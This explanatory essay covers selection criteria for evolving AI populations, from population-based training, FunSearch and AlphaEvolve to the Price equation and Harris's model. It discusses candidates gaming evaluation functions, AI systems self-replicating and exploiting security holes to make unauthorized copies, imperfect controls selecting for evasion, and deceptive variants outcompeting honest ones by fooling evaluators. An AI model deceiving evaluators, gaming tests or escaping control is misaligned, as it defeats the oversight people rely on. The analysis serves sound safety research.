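# Choosing selection criteria for evolving populations of AI systems

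## How selection among AI systems works and who sets the criterion

Some developers improve AI systems through a process that resembles animal breeding. They keep many variants, score them, copy the better ones with changes, drop the rest, and repeat. The variants form a population. The selection criterion is the rule, score or practice that determines which variants are copied, and the evaluator is the person, program or other AI model that applies it. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing agents and to find new mathematical constructions. Since July 2026, Google has offered a version of it to all customers of its cloud service.

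A population of AI systems shifts toward whichever systems are copied most. Copying spreads bad systems as efficiently as good ones, so the result depends on whether the selection criterion matches what people want from the systems. People therefore argue over who should choose the criterion, and they draw on evolutionary biology and economics as much as on computer science.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

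Selection works when the members of a population differ from one another, the differences affect how many copies each member leaves, and the copies resemble their originals. DNA produces this resemblance in organisms, but almost anything a computer can store can produce it in AI systems.

A neural network can pass on its weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, and its training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. A system built on a large language model (a network that produces text and code) can pass on its prompt, the written instructions that steer the model. A program can pass on its source code. Whole agents can also be members of a population. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), a population of coding agents evolves alongside a population of code components, and in principle an entire ensemble can be a member of a larger one.

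AI systems can pass on what they have learned, which organisms mostly cannot do through their genes. A copy of a network trained for a million steps keeps the results of all that training. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, cites this inheritance of acquired traits in its 2026 warning about how fast AI could evolve. Variation also doesn't have to be random, since a language model can rewrite a program with a purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) points out that biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI might design a descendant that has little in common with its parent after one generation.

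### Population-based training

Someone has to choose a network's training settings before it starts to learn, and the best settings often change during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems by letting a population of networks find the settings while it trained. The procedure for game-playing agents was as follows.

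1. The program trains between 10 and 80 networks in parallel, each with its own settings. Training here means gradient descent: a long series of small changes to the weights, each in a direction that improves the network's training objective.
2. It scores each network by its average reward over the last ten episodes of play.
3. Once a network has trained for 1 to 10 million steps since its last turn, the program checks its rank. A network in the bottom 20 percent loses its weights and settings and receives those of a network drawn at random from the top 20 percent.
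4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random.
5. Training continues from the copied weights under the new settings, and the cycle starts again.

Each network goes through selection when it is ready and needs only the current scores, weights and settings of the others, so no central process has to stop all the networks at once.

These older results show what copying adds. On a set of 3D tasks, a population of 40 reached 106 percent of human performance, against 93 percent for 40 networks whose randomly chosen settings never changed. On four Atari games, the figure rose from 147 to 181 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Copying only weights or only settings did worse than copying both. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic results, because the method is greedy and a small population soon runs out of alternatives. Starting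 over with the settings reached by the end of training also did worse than the full procedure, so the benefit came from the changing schedule of settings that a lineage (a variant and its descendants) developed during training, not from any one good setting.

### Program search with language models

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that applies selection to programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and writes a function that scores any candidate solution. FunSearch picks two programs from its database, favoring high scorers, and places them in a prompt in order of score, labeled version 0 and version 1. A language model then writes version 2. FunSearch runs the new program, discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or returns something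 invalid, and otherwise stores it with its score. Then it picks two programs again. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

The language model's weights stay frozen throughout, so all the improvement accumulates in the database. To stop the population from settling on one idea too early, FunSearch splits it into "islands" that evolve separately. It periodically deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with a copy of a top program from a surviving one. One search produced a program that builds a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any such set known at the time.

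Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present AlphaEvolve as the successor to FunSearch, using the same loop on a larger scale. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. Its evaluator can run for hours and return several scores. Users can set up tests of increasing difficulty, so that weak candidates are eliminated before the more demanding tests begin. The prompt instructions can also evolve, in a separate database. Humans supply the starting program, any background knowledge and, most importantly, the evaluation criteria, and AlphaEvolve works out how to meet those criteria.

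AlphaEvolve is now a commercial tool. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced its general release on July 9, 2026, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. A customer provides a seed program and an evaluator, runs the evaluator on its own machines, and sends back only the scores. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4 percent. Google has applied AlphaEvolve to chip circuits, database software and compilers. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data, and only top-ranked programs that also give correct results go back into the program database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at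 scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source versions of the idea.

### Reward, criterion, fitness and intended value

Four things are easy to confuse in these systems: the reward a variant trains on, the criterion used to select it, its fitness, and its value to the people responsible for it.

A single system's training reward and selection criterion can differ, and often that is the reason to have both. Jaderberg and colleagues show this with a toy problem. The goal is to maximize 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero. Two workers start at x = y = 0.9, and neither can train on the goal directly. One can only train to shrink x, and the other can only train to shrink y. Without selection, each finishes with a value of about 0.4. If the program instead checks the true value every four steps, moves the weaker worker to the better one's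 position, and slightly changes the direction in which it trains, the pair reaches the peak. This works because selection supplies information that neither training objective contains.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game set in the shooter Quake III Arena. Each five-minute match produces only one win or loss, which is too little feedback to teach an agent which of its thousands of actions helped. Each agent therefore trained on its own internal reward, which scored events such as capturing a flag. The population process selected agents only on winning, and it replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations also changed the internal rewards, so over many rounds the process favored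 rewards that produced winners. Agents that trained on the win signal alone learned nothing, and agents with hand-tuned rewards leveled off at a lower skill. A pair of the evolved agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

A variant's fitness is the number of copies it gets in the next generation, whatever the reason. The selection criterion is usually the main reason but seldom the only one. FunSearch favors shorter programs as well as higher-scoring ones, and when it discards a poorly performing subpopulation (an "island"), it also loses any decent programs there. In population-based training, an agent that gets a reward by luck spreads quickly through the population. Two developers could use the same score with different copying rules and end up with different populations.

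Intended value is what the responsible people want. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a model that predicts who will repay a loan. Its developers may select it for accuracy, but accuracy is only a proxy for the ultimate goal of efficient lending that respects legal and moral norms. A criterion is misspecified if it ranks variants differently than their intended value would.

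Even mathematicians, who can often state their goals exactly, have trouble setting a selection criterion. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but candidates still sometimes raised their scores without solving anything, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the function scored incorrectly. Intended value may also be partly unsettled when selection begins. The mathematicians often did not fully know what to ask for at the start, and they found out by seeing what the search produced from their first attempt and then rewriting the problem, a process Bäuerle and colleagues call "intentmaking."

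### The Price equation

Biologists have an exact way to keep track of how selection on one quantity moves another. George Price published it in 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a short modern account. Let z be any trait one can put a number on. Let w be a variant's relative fitness, which is its number of copies divided by the population's average number of copies. Write E for the average over the population and Δz for the difference between a variant's trait and that of its offspring. Then

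**ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

The change in the average trait has two parts, selection and transmission. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The transmission term covers changes between parents and offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

Each variant contributes to the new generation in proportion to w, and its offspring have trait value z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves the difference E(wz) − E(z) plus the term E(w Δz). The difference is the covariance of w and z because w averages 1.

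The equation doesn't depend on biology or on any assumption about how the copying works. Some critics see this generality as a weakness. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but uninformative. Gardner concedes that the equation by itself predicts nothing, but replies that it defines selection in full generality, which no particular model can do. For AI populations, the equation is useful for bookkeeping because it separates the effects of copying from those of rewriting.

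Take three equally common variants, A, B and C, and let each round of selection copy them exactly.

| Variant | Fitness | Intended value | Share at start | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/14 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 9/14 |

At the start, mean fitness is 2 and mean intended value is 3. After one round, mean fitness rises to (1 + 4 + 9)/6, or 2.33, while mean intended value falls to (5 + 8 + 0)/6, or 2.17. The equation gives the same drop of 0.83. Relative fitness is 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so its covariance with intended value is (2.5 + 4 + 0)/3 − 3 = −0.83, and the transmission term is zero because the copies are exact. A second round takes mean fitness to 2.57 and mean intended value to 1.5. Eventually C takes over, with fitness 3 and intended value 0. Anyone tracking only fitness would see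 steady progress while intended value fell to zero.

If C has an intended value of 6 instead of 0, the outcome reverses. The criterion is still misspecified because it ranks A and B in the wrong order, but the covariance is now +0.17 and mean intended value rises from 5 to 5.17. A flawed criterion can do good as long as the variants it favors happen to be valuable. The outcome depends on the covariance in the current population, which can change when new variants appear.

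The transmission term matters just as much in AI, perhaps more. With the original numbers, if the rewriting step adds 1 to the intended value of every copy, the mean rises from 3 to 3.17 even though selection lowered it by 0.83. A developer who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect the criterion. Rewriting can also work against selection. Harris shows that without mutation, mean fitness can never fall, because each round raises it by the variance of fitness divided by its mean (here 0.67/2, the observed rise of 0.33). Once systems design their own descendants, this is no longer guaranteed, and without further assumptions fitness can even shrink toward zero.

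### Who does the selecting

In the model in Harris, humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, which sets fitness, while the systems determine what those descendants are like. In the terms of the Price equation, humans control selection and AIs control transmission. Real systems divide selection further. Maarten Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) argues that the danger from evolving AI depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

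Most often a designer sets the criterion. In this arrangement, called designer-set selection, one party writes the criterion and controls copying. For example, the online retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its 28-day demand forecasts. Its data scientists wrote a metric that combined the first seven days with the full period and added a strict penalty for forecasting too low. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that the search cut forecast error by more than 5 percent in 200 iterations. The penalty reflects a business judgment that running short of stock is worse than holding too much, and the search did not revise it.

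In interactive evolution, users look at the variants and choose which ones will breed. One person soon tires of the task, so some systems spread it over many people who, as Lehman notes, need not coordinate. On Picbreeder, a website from the 2000s, visitors picked the pictures they liked from those drawn by small neural networks, without any written definition of a good picture. The networks behind the chosen pictures then produced offspring. Selection that results from the separate choices of many users, buyers or agents is called distributed selection.

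Other AI agents can also help determine which candidates survive, as opponents or as judges. Researchers set winning as the criterion for the Capture the Flag agents, but the agents played each other, so each one's survival depended on how well the rest of the population played. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reviews each candidate program and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, and to discard programs that score poorly. In that case, the designer delegates part of the criterion to a model whose judgments may be wrong.

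Finally, systems may evaluate their own variants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results, and places it in the same family as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-modifying coding agent. Such an agent has more power over selection than an AlphaEvolve candidate, but running the evaluation gives it less power than choosing the criterion would. Lo and Zhao's model treats these separately. The agent decides how many variants to try, and the target it measures them against may or may not be the one its developers intended.

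### Four positions and three questions

There are four main views on how to set the criterion. The first is that a designer should write it and control copying. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry urge this in the paper behind The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, which contrasts "breeder" scenarios under human control with "ecosystem" scenarios outside it. The second is to leave selection to exchange among many users, buyers and agents, each acting on knowledge that no central party has. The third is to learn the criterion from human judgments of particular cases, because people can often tell which of two outcomes they prefer even when they can't state how they weigh one aim against another. Fourth, some researchers would keep a varied population and fix no single objective, because a variant that looks useless by today's measure may be a step toward something better.

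They disagree on three questions. The first is whether one designer can obtain the information that a good criterion requires, or whether some of it exists only once many parties make their choices. The second is what happens to a population when the criterion is wrong, and whether anything corrects the error in time. The third is what makes a criterion hold up under strong selection.

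## The case for a designer who sets the criterion

The argument for putting one party in charge of selection starts from what selection tends to produce when nobody is in charge. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray did not define success. Parasites evolved that skipped the demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Hosts evolved resistance, hyperparasites followed, and when cooperative programs appeared, cheats invaded them. *Evolvable AI*, the April 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), uses the experiment as part of its evidence, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

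Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans impose the fitness criterion and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn in their abstract that selfish replication in an ecosystem "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Most evolutionary methods in AI today fit the breeder scenario. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve prompts, and AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning from basic mathematical operations. People chose the tests in all three. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, and they want AI development to stay in it.

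### Competition and imperfect control

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that ordinary competition among companies and militaries could be enough to start an AI ecosystem, even without an escaped program. His premises are that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition wears down safety measures. "Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

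Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options. They may seldom use the extra ones, but they do better whenever breaking the law gives them an advantage, and other companies copy what does better. Hendrycks adds that a system can win users by being useful or by only appearing useful. One careful developer can't fix this alone, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete its own.

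Hendrycks also sketches an optimistic future in which a single trustworthy laboratory finds the recipe for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. The intentions of its researchers then shape nearly all advanced AI, so one designer sets the selection criterion almost everywhere. Hendrycks considers this future highly improbable. The argument therefore supports a central designer only conditionally. If competition over copying causes the damage, ending the competition would prevent it, but the same competition makes any such arrangement hard to reach. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could hold natural selection back.

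In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping AI systems' reproduction under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". They use the examples of antibiotics and pesticides to argue that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that defeat it.

Making a control stricter isn't enough, because it can increase the advantage of variants that evade it. If a control removes 50 percent of unauthorized copies, a variant with a trick that cuts its chance of removal by a tenth, to 45 percent, survives 1.1 times as often as its rivals. If the control removes 99 percent, the same trick cuts the variant's chance of removal to 89.1 percent, and it survives almost 11 times as often. The stricter control leaves far fewer survivors, so evasive variants have fewer chances to arise.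 But if they keep arising, their share of the population grows faster under near-perfect control than under lax control.

The same reasoning favors one controller over many. If 100 independent parties each have a 99 percent chance of keeping their systems contained, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. A single party with the same odds has a 99 percent chance. This comparison assumes that one escape is enough to start uncontrolled evolution and that a single party would be as careful as each of the hundred. It also ignores the fact that if one party writes the criterion for everybody, its mistakes affect everybody.

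The paper's proposals target each part of the evolutionary loop. Humans would have to approve any deployment or self-hosting by an AI system. Developers would track the origin of adapters (small sets of added weights that modify a model) and of merges (models made by combining others), since both carry inherited traits. Routine tests would put deception at a disadvantage. The proposals also include licenses, staged releases and audits.

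In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators cannot act on the breeder and ecosystem labels until someone turns them into measurements. They propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next, whether it has ways to vary them, what pressures select among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. Developers of high-impact systems would keep lineage records and sign each variant so that they could revoke it. This proposal also strengthens the case for an accountable designer, because a regulator can demand lineage records only from somebody who keeps them.

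### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to argue against Hendrycks's conclusion. They accept that AI development can meet the three minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in fitness), but dog breeding meets them too, and dogs are mostly friendly. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they place evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how smoothly fitness changes from one design to the next. AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case, because engineers borrow improvements across lineages, make large planned leaps, and have some idea beforehand of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more intelligently a process is directed, the less reason there is to expect it to produce selfishness.

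In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry describes an animal as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Breeders select strongly against aggression toward people, and a dog that attacks a person usually leaves no puppies. Some breeds are aggressive toward other animals because breeders wanted that trait. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam and find their own mates.

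Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that farm animals are a misleading precedent. Breeders selected cattle for milk and corn for the size of the cob, and neither trait helps the organism escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets humans stay in control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection for playing strength took chess computers far past the best grandmasters without making them any harder to control. The example shows that ability need not bring a drive to dominate. But it is weak evidence about agents that write code and operate other computers, because skill at chess gives a program no means of influencing its operators.

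The two sides also disagree about whether control has to be central. Anybody can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all take part in selecting AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a firm breeds for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement, and attackers for offensive capability. Boudry sees all these people as breeders. Thousands of people with different tastes produced dog breeds and medieval crop varieties, often without realizing it, and their differences made convergence on one type less likely. An AI bred to hook its users does harm, but the harm comes from human motives, as it did with cigarettes.

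I would put more weight on who can stop a bad lineage than on whose motives produced it. A market for engagement can fill with manipulative systems even when humans make every choice, and no one in that market can reverse the trend. We can use Boudry's distinction to assign blame, but it doesn't give anyone the control over copying that makes domestication reassuring.

### The exchange of July 2026

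In July, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first argue from precaution that when the outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of human society, policy should address the worst of them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution can also cause harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a stricter rule, but doubts that machine learning experts are the right people to judge whether a machine would have drives at all.

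Evaluators of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behavior, because they won't understand the internal workings, and behavioral tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues therefore conclude that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. Boudry accepts the premise but points out that dog breeders selected for looks and temperament for millennia without knowing any genetics. This precedent is reassuring only if the worst failure of an AI system would do about as much harm as a dangerous dog.

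They also read the current evidence differently. In April, the paper said known agents could not fully self-replicate. The July reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited security holes to make unauthorized copies. Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that they could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry expects any AI that went feral to face an arms race with its hunters, as computer viruses have, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

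Both sides agree that blind evolution among self-replicating AI systems would be dangerous, that breeding is fundamentally different from it, and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also treats breeder-like control as the safer course, but warns that an escape is always possible. The two sides disagree about how near the danger is and whether many uncoordinated humans count as a breeder.

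### Harris's model of self-designing systems

Human control over copying isn't enough to guarantee a good result, and Harris presents a model for working out what else is needed. In the model, programs design new programs, while humans set each program's fitness, f, by allocating computing power and can refuse to run a proposed design. Old designs never recur, so the possible histories form a tree that branches forever from one root program.

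Start with one unit of program n and let Zₙ(s) be the total size of its lineage after s generations. Each generation multiplies that size by the lineage's average fitness at the time. The lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation:

**gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞**

A lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, across generations, of its average fitness. For example, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. After three generations B's lineage leads by 4 to 3, and after ten by 512 to 3. The long-run growth factors are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's lineage takes over, although a designer who compared only the two original programs would have chosen A.

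Biology has a related effect, called survival of the flattest. Harris gives a formula for the growth rate of a population on a fitness peak while mutations scatter its offspring. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is half as wide as the typical mutation supports a growth factor of about 0.34, while a peak of height 1 that is twice as wide as the typical mutation supports about 0.61. The lower peak supports the higher growth factor because most offspring born on it stay on it.

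Fitness can also fall, no matter how faithfully humans reward it. Suppose each program proposes only one successor, half as fit as itself. Fitness runs 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and on toward zero, and so does the lineage exponent. Selection can't prevent this because each generation contains only one design. Even a capable system might propose worse descendants, since Harris notes that a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step toward long-term success, and nothing in the basic model rules out a permanent drop.

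A branching example shows how selection works when there are different lineages to choose from. The root has a fitness of 1, and each program has two equally likely children, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A lineage that always steps upward approaches a fitness of 2 without reaching it, so the root's exponent is 2. Any step down permanently lowers the fitness a lineage can approach. The root's less fit child has a fitness of 1/2, and its descendants can approach 1 but never exceed it. A child's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes all of the child's descendants. Lineages with lower exponents than the root's shrink to a vanishing share of the population.

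### The locking condition

Harris looks for a condition that makes fitness climb reliably. A weak condition is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a child at least as fit as itself. If the highest reachable fitness is f*, the long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least ηf*. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, this lower bound is only 0.2, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

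The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to f*, and nearly the whole population ends up with fitness arbitrarily close to f*.

The proof compares two growth rates, illustrated here with η = 0.1 and f* = 2 as before and a fitness threshold of 1.9. A locked lineage with a fitness of 1.95 grows by a factor of 1.95 every generation. Everything other than the locked lineages above the threshold grows by a factor of at most 1.9. This is true of programs below the threshold because their fitness is lower than 1.9. When an unlocked program is above the threshold, at least a tenth of its offspring are locked, which leaves a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the unlocked ones. The locked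 lineages above the threshold therefore outgrow everything else, and the same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2. At these rates the guaranteed advantage is 2.6 percent per generation, so a thousandfold gain could take about 266 generations.

The drawback of locking is that almost the entire population eventually consists of copies that no longer design anything new. But locking also gives some support to the case for a designer. A party that controls copying could approximate the condition by always running unchanged copies of tested programs alongside the new proposals, a rule that nobody can impose in an ecosystem.

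The upper limit on fitness matters as much as the locking. Without the limit, a new program can be so fit that its offspring vastly outnumber all the locked copies made before it. If most of those offspring are failures, failures briefly make up most of the population, and this can happen repeatedly.

The model assumes that programs don't communicate, respond to what humans do, or combine code from several parents. The last assumption already does not hold for FunSearch, which builds each prompt from two stored programs.

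### What high fitness does for intended value

Harris calls intended value "utility". Two programs with the same fitness f may differ in utility, but their expected utility, μ(f), is the same. If μ is continuous and bounded and the locking result holds, the population's expected utility converges to μ(f*).

That is the utility that comes with the highest fitness, which may not be the highest utility. In the three-variant example used earlier with the Price equation, the fittest variant had zero utility, so a population that converged on it would too. The theorem makes the outcome predictable, but whether the outcome is good depends on the criterion.

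A lower bound on utility matters because, without one, a shrinking share of bad programs can do growing damage. Suppose each good program has a utility of 10 and each bad one has a utility of −1,000. When 1 percent are bad, average utility is −0.1. When the share falls to 0.001 percent, the average rises to 9.99. But if the loss from each bad program grows a hundredfold every time their share falls tenfold, then at 0.001 percent each bad program has a utility of −1 billion and the average is about −9,990. Harris gives an extreme version in which utility is the logarithm of fitness, so a single program with zero fitness makes average utility minus infinity.

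This bears on the July dispute about testing. Selecting dogs by their behavior worked because a dog can do only limited harm. If a rare failure in an AI system could be catastrophic, breeding the population for excellent average performance provides little assurance of safety, and behavioral tests are worst at finding such failures.

Harris's result on deception is more troubling for the domestication argument. Suppose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the human evaluators, and the two traits evolve independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population converges on the maximum of both, because the largest total requires the largest value of each part.

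For example, if capability contributes up to 3 to fitness and deception up to 1, an honest system at full capability has a fitness of 3 and an equally capable deceiver has 4. If deceivers start as 1 percent of the population and both kinds copy themselves exactly, deceivers make up 15 percent after ten generations and 76 percent after twenty. Capability has not fallen, so a designer watching performance would see nothing wrong.

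Boudry argues that current language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In Boudry's view, a truly Darwinian case would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both heritable and rewarded. Harris's model meets that description with humans in full control of copying, so no ecosystem is needed. The outcome depends on whether deception raises or lowers fitness on balance. Boudry believes it lowers fitness, because laboratories retrain models that they catch deceiving. That is a fair point about the deception they catch, but models are still rewarded for deception that evaluators miss.

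### Objective criteria and their limits

Harris tentatively advises keeping fitness bounded and basing it on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. If no person assigns the score, a system can't gain extra copies by persuading people, which removes the pressure to deceive human evaluators. Harris concedes that systems may still exploit flaws in the test, as some AlphaEvolve candidates did.

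A criterion set by a designer suits the jobs AlphaEvolve already does, such as routing a warehouse or speeding up a computation. Bounds are also easy to set for these jobs, but if a cap is too low, many variants reach it and get the same number of copies, so selection no longer favors the better ones.

Much of what people want from AI, such as tactful advice or fair loan decisions, has no objective score, which makes it difficult to include in a criterion. A designer could select only on what can be measured, but the unmeasured traits would still change, in whatever direction happens to accompany high scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see as a step toward open-ended evolution and Boudry sees as ordinary breeding, selects its coding agents largely by their results on two sets of programming problems. Those results are objective, but they don't show whether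 anyone would want to maintain the code.

Another option is to use human judgment only as a gate, similar to the approvals that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose. People would approve or reject each variant, and an objective score would decide how many copies the approved ones get. In Harris's additive model, any additional persuasion brings more copies. With a gate, deception would help only systems that would otherwise be rejected, which reduces the incentive to deceive but doesn't remove it.

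Even with an objective test, the designer still has to make judgments, because someone has to choose the task and decide what a good result is worth. In the loan example, the designer must decide how much accuracy to give up for fairer treatment of applicants before any program can compute a score.

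## The case for selection through exchange among many agents

To weigh accuracy against fairness in a loan model, a designer needs to know a lot about borrowers, lenders and what each group cares about. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single party can have that kind of knowledge about a whole society. He was writing about central planning, but his argument is the main support for distributed selection. Several AI researchers have also built small economies in which programs earn money from one another and disappear if they go broke.

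### Dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has the complete knowledge of resources, techniques and preferences that would let them work out the best use of resources by logic alone. That knowledge exists only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces scattered among many people, and only the individuals know how much their various aims matter.

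Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they lack local knowledge, such as that a certain machine is standing idle or a ship is about to leave half empty. He considered a shipper who makes a living by filling such ships as useful as someone who knows a better technique. Statistical reports to a central office can't replace this local knowledge, because they lump together items that differ in place or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

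People with local knowledge still need to know something about everyone else's situation, and prices provide that information. Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because a manufacturer has found a new use for the metal. Tin buyers don't need to know which. They see a higher price, use less tin and switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though only a handful know what caused the shortage.

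A benchmark score can leave out local circumstances, a weakness Hayek saw in statistics. A designer might rank loan models by accuracy on a national sample and copy only the top one. But a lender in a fishing town, where boats earn nothing in winter, might do better with the fifth-ranked model. Under distributed selection, the lender can keep using that model without having to explain the town's seasonal income to anyone.

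Some knowledge is hard to explain. *AI won't fix central planning*, Cosmos Institute's recent restatement of Hayek's case, describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but who couldn't list the cues. Developers could record such meetings and train a model on them, but they would have to decide what to record, and a file with the transcript, the financial figures and the outcome would leave out the handshake and the pauses. Defenders of planning reply that better sensors and models could capture much of this.

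### Competition as discovery

Hayek's 1945 argument is about knowledge that somebody already has. His 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), goes further and treats competition as a way to find out things that nobody would otherwise learn or use. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. On this account, people discover even which things count as goods, and how scarce they are, through competition.

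The Cosmos Institute gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys repeatedly showed no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979. People came to want a Walkman partly because it existed, so no survey could have measured the demand beforehand.

Hayek (2002) also accepted two uncomfortable consequences. First, if competition is useful only when the answer is unknown, nobody can check how much of the answer it found in those cases. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. Second, a market has no overall ranking of goals. In an economy in the strict sense, such as a single organization, someone directs resources toward one ordered set of goals. In a market order, which Hayek called a "catallaxy", participants pursue their own goals, and nothing ensures that the goals most people consider important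 come first.

### What carries over to programs

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed using trade and prices to organize large computer systems. These systems would be built from sealed programs, which cannot read or tamper with one another's contents and exchange information only by mutual consent. Knowledge is therefore dispersed by design, and programs can have as little information about one another as people do.

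But a developer can copy an agent in seconds, whereas a shipper can't copy thirty years of experience into a colleague's head. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) favors markets for AI agents, yet the advantages it lists for them include perfect copying and perfect sharing of what each has learned. The better agents are at copying and sharing, the less the 1945 argument applies to what they know. It still applies to what their users know, since copying an agent doesn't copy its users' circumstances.

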